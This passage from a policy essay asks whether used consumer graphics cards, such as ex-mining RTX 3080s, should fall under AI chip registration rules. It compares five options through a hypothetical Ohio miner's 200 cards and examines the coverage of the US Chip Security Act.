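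As conditions of the proposed exemption, governments would try to stop any one buyer from stockpiling cards, and might ask distributors to prove that a random sample of them had gone to ordinary consumers. A small tax on general-purpose chips, or on fast networking, could steer most buyers towards hardware like games consoles, which make it hard to run arbitrary software.

Baker and colleagues point out a drawback of low thresholds. They estimate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs match 33 H100s, so a rule that applied to 33 H100s could also apply to a large internet café. They must have newer cards in mind, since 100 RTX 3080s match only 6 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 12 in 8-bit. A threshold could therefore apply to a café with new computers but not to a room full of old mining cards.

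Barnett's paper makes the main argument against exemption. Even if governments know where most chips are, the rest could be enough for a large, unmonitored training run. The paper cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by 3 to 60 times a year. A job that needs 1,000 H100s today would need only 12 in about four years at the slowest of those rates, or in about 13 months at the fastest. The Ohio miner's 200 cards have roughly the computing power of 12 H100s, although their slow connections would make them much less useful for training.

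This reply matters most while the dangerous amount of computing power lies somewhere between a few dozen and a few thousand H100s. Above that range, collecting enough old cards is impractical. Far below it, registration wouldn't help much either. Barnett suggests that if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could probably no longer control AI through hardware.

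Aarne and Petrie argue that malicious users who wanted to run a powerful model, rather than train one, probably couldn't get its weights (its parameters), because safeguards on data-centre chips would protect the weights. But some developers publish their weights. Barnett puts the size of the top open models at about 1 terabyte. Two hundred RTX 3080s, with 2 terabytes of memory between them, could hold such a model, though it would probably run slowly. The case for exemption is weaker if developers publish dangerous models.

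A government can ask someone who has 5,000 cards in a warehouse to register them without recalling any. The difficulty of recalling cards is a good reason to leave individual owners alone, but a weaker reason to exempt an owner of that size.

### Five options for used cards

This table compares five possible rules as if each had been in force in October 2022, when the Ohio miner sold half of his 200 RTX 3080s to a dealer and half on eBay. The ratings are judgements, since no country appears to have tried any of these rules on graphics cards.

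| Option | Coverage | Cost | Privacy | Likely compliance | Effect on the 200 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | None | Almost none | No new data | Nothing to comply with | No new records |
| Registration at the next sale | Grows slowly; misses cards nobody resells | High, with millions of small reports | Poor; lists private buyers | Fair on large marketplaces, poor for cash sales | Up to 200 entries |
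| Duties on bulk dealers | Cards that pass through dealers | Low per card | Fairly good; mostly business records | Good among established dealers | 100 entries |
| Limit on cards in one place | Large collections | Moderate, mainly for inspections | Good for households | Good among companies; evaders can split their cards up | May cover the miner before the sale, but no buyer |
| Buy-back | Cards that owners choose to sell | Very high | Good | Voluntary; depends on the price | Could remove all 200 |

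Under an exemption, the miner's sale would leave the same records as before. Spot checks on distributors might have caught his purchase, because no ordinary consumer orders 200 cards, but they wouldn't help with cards already sold.

A registry could add cards already sold by registering them at their next sale. If a fifth of all cards changed hands each year and half of those sales led to a registration, the registry would gain 10% of the remaining unregistered cards annually and cover 41% of all cards after five years (1 − 0.9⁵). Perfect compliance would raise that to 67%, still leaving out a third of the cards. The resale and compliance rates are invented for illustration.

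Compliance would probably be poor outside the big marketplaces, because an unregistered graphics card would still work and, unlike a car without number plates, would be used at home, where police are unlikely to see it. eBay could refuse listings without a serial number, which would bring the miner's 100 online sales into the registry. The government would then hold the names and addresses of up to 100 households to account for the equivalent of six H100s.

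**Duties on bulk dealers.** The dealer would register the 100 cards it bought and report where each one went, or at least report customers who bought many. Sastry and colleagues mention a US precedent for cash, under which a business must report receiving more than $10,000 in one transaction or several related ones. Counting related card sales together would also catch a large lot split into smaller purchases.

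A dollar threshold would suit graphics cards less well, because their prices change. In October 2022, 18 RTX 3080s were worth more than $10,000 on eBay, but by May 2023 it took 22 to exceed that amount. With a threshold based on computing power, the number of cards needed to reach it would not change with their price.

Auditors wouldn't need to check every card. Aarne and Petrie use a formula for finding tampered chips that also works for false entries in a dealer's log:

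Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Here *p* is the share of entries the auditor checks and *n* is the number of false ones. If the dealer lied about all 100 cards, checking 5% of its entries would expose at least one lie 99% of the time. If it lied about only five, the chance would be 23%. Audits are good at catching large diversions but not small ones, which is acceptable if the purpose is to find large collections.

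A registry could require owners who keep more than a set number of cards in one place to register them and accept inspections. Three of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would start monitoring or licensing at a specified amount of processing power. This table converts those amounts into numbers of RTX 3080s.

| Where regulation begins | RTX 3080s, counting 16-bit arithmetic | RTX 3080s, counting 8-bit arithmetic |
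|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | about 270 | about 130 |
| 100 quadrillion operations a second | about 1,700 | about 420 |
| 1 quintillion operations a second | about 16,800 | about 4,200 |

Even the strictest of these limits wouldn't affect an ordinary gamer. Whether it applied to the miner's 200 cards would depend on which kind of arithmetic counts, so the rule would have to specify it. After the sale, no household's single card would reach the limit, and neither would the dealer's 100 cards unless the dealer had other stock.

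An owner could avoid the limit by putting 100 cards in each of several buildings. Counting all the cards an owner controls would close that loophole in principle, but inspectors would still have to find the buildings, and a room of 100 cards doesn't stand out. Dealers could help by reporting customers who buy a lot of cards, so the dealer rule and the limit would work better together than separately. Someone who owns one card wouldn't have to do anything under either rule.

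Buying back 5.3 million RTX 3080s at $458 each, the average eBay price in May 2023, would cost about $2.4 billion, not counting administration. A large programme would also raise the price. People would probably offer their worst cards first, and some would spend the money on faster cards. At the rate manufacturers shipped graphics cards in 2021, they could replace all 5.3 million in about six weeks.

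A buy-back would have made more sense in the autumn of 2022, when many miners wanted to sell quickly. The Ohio miner would probably have sold all 200 cards for their eBay value of $112,400 and been glad to avoid 100 trips to the post office. Now that the cards are scattered, a government would have to persuade each owner separately.

### What would the US bills cover?

The main US proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop advanced AI chips from being smuggled to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, that version would require a security mechanism for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to help show whether a chip had been diverted.

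The Commerce Department would choose the tracking method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements from companies, and location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

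The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026, but it could pass as part of the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported in October that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill. In November, according to Newsroom America, the Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to their version. Rehman expected the final text in December.

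The Chip Security Act is unlikely to cover ex-mining cards. The bill introduced in 2025 defined covered products by the export-control categories for advanced chips. If the final text keeps that definition, it could apply to an RTX 4090, but not to the Nvidia gaming cards that were mining Ethereum at the Merge, because none of them is on the controlled list.

The bill could apply to some second-hand chips, because it covers re-exports and transfers abroad as well as first sales. A used H100 that one company in Singapore sold to another might need a security mechanism. The bill would not cover sales within the United States, so it would not have applied if the Ohio miner had sold his dealer 100 H100s.
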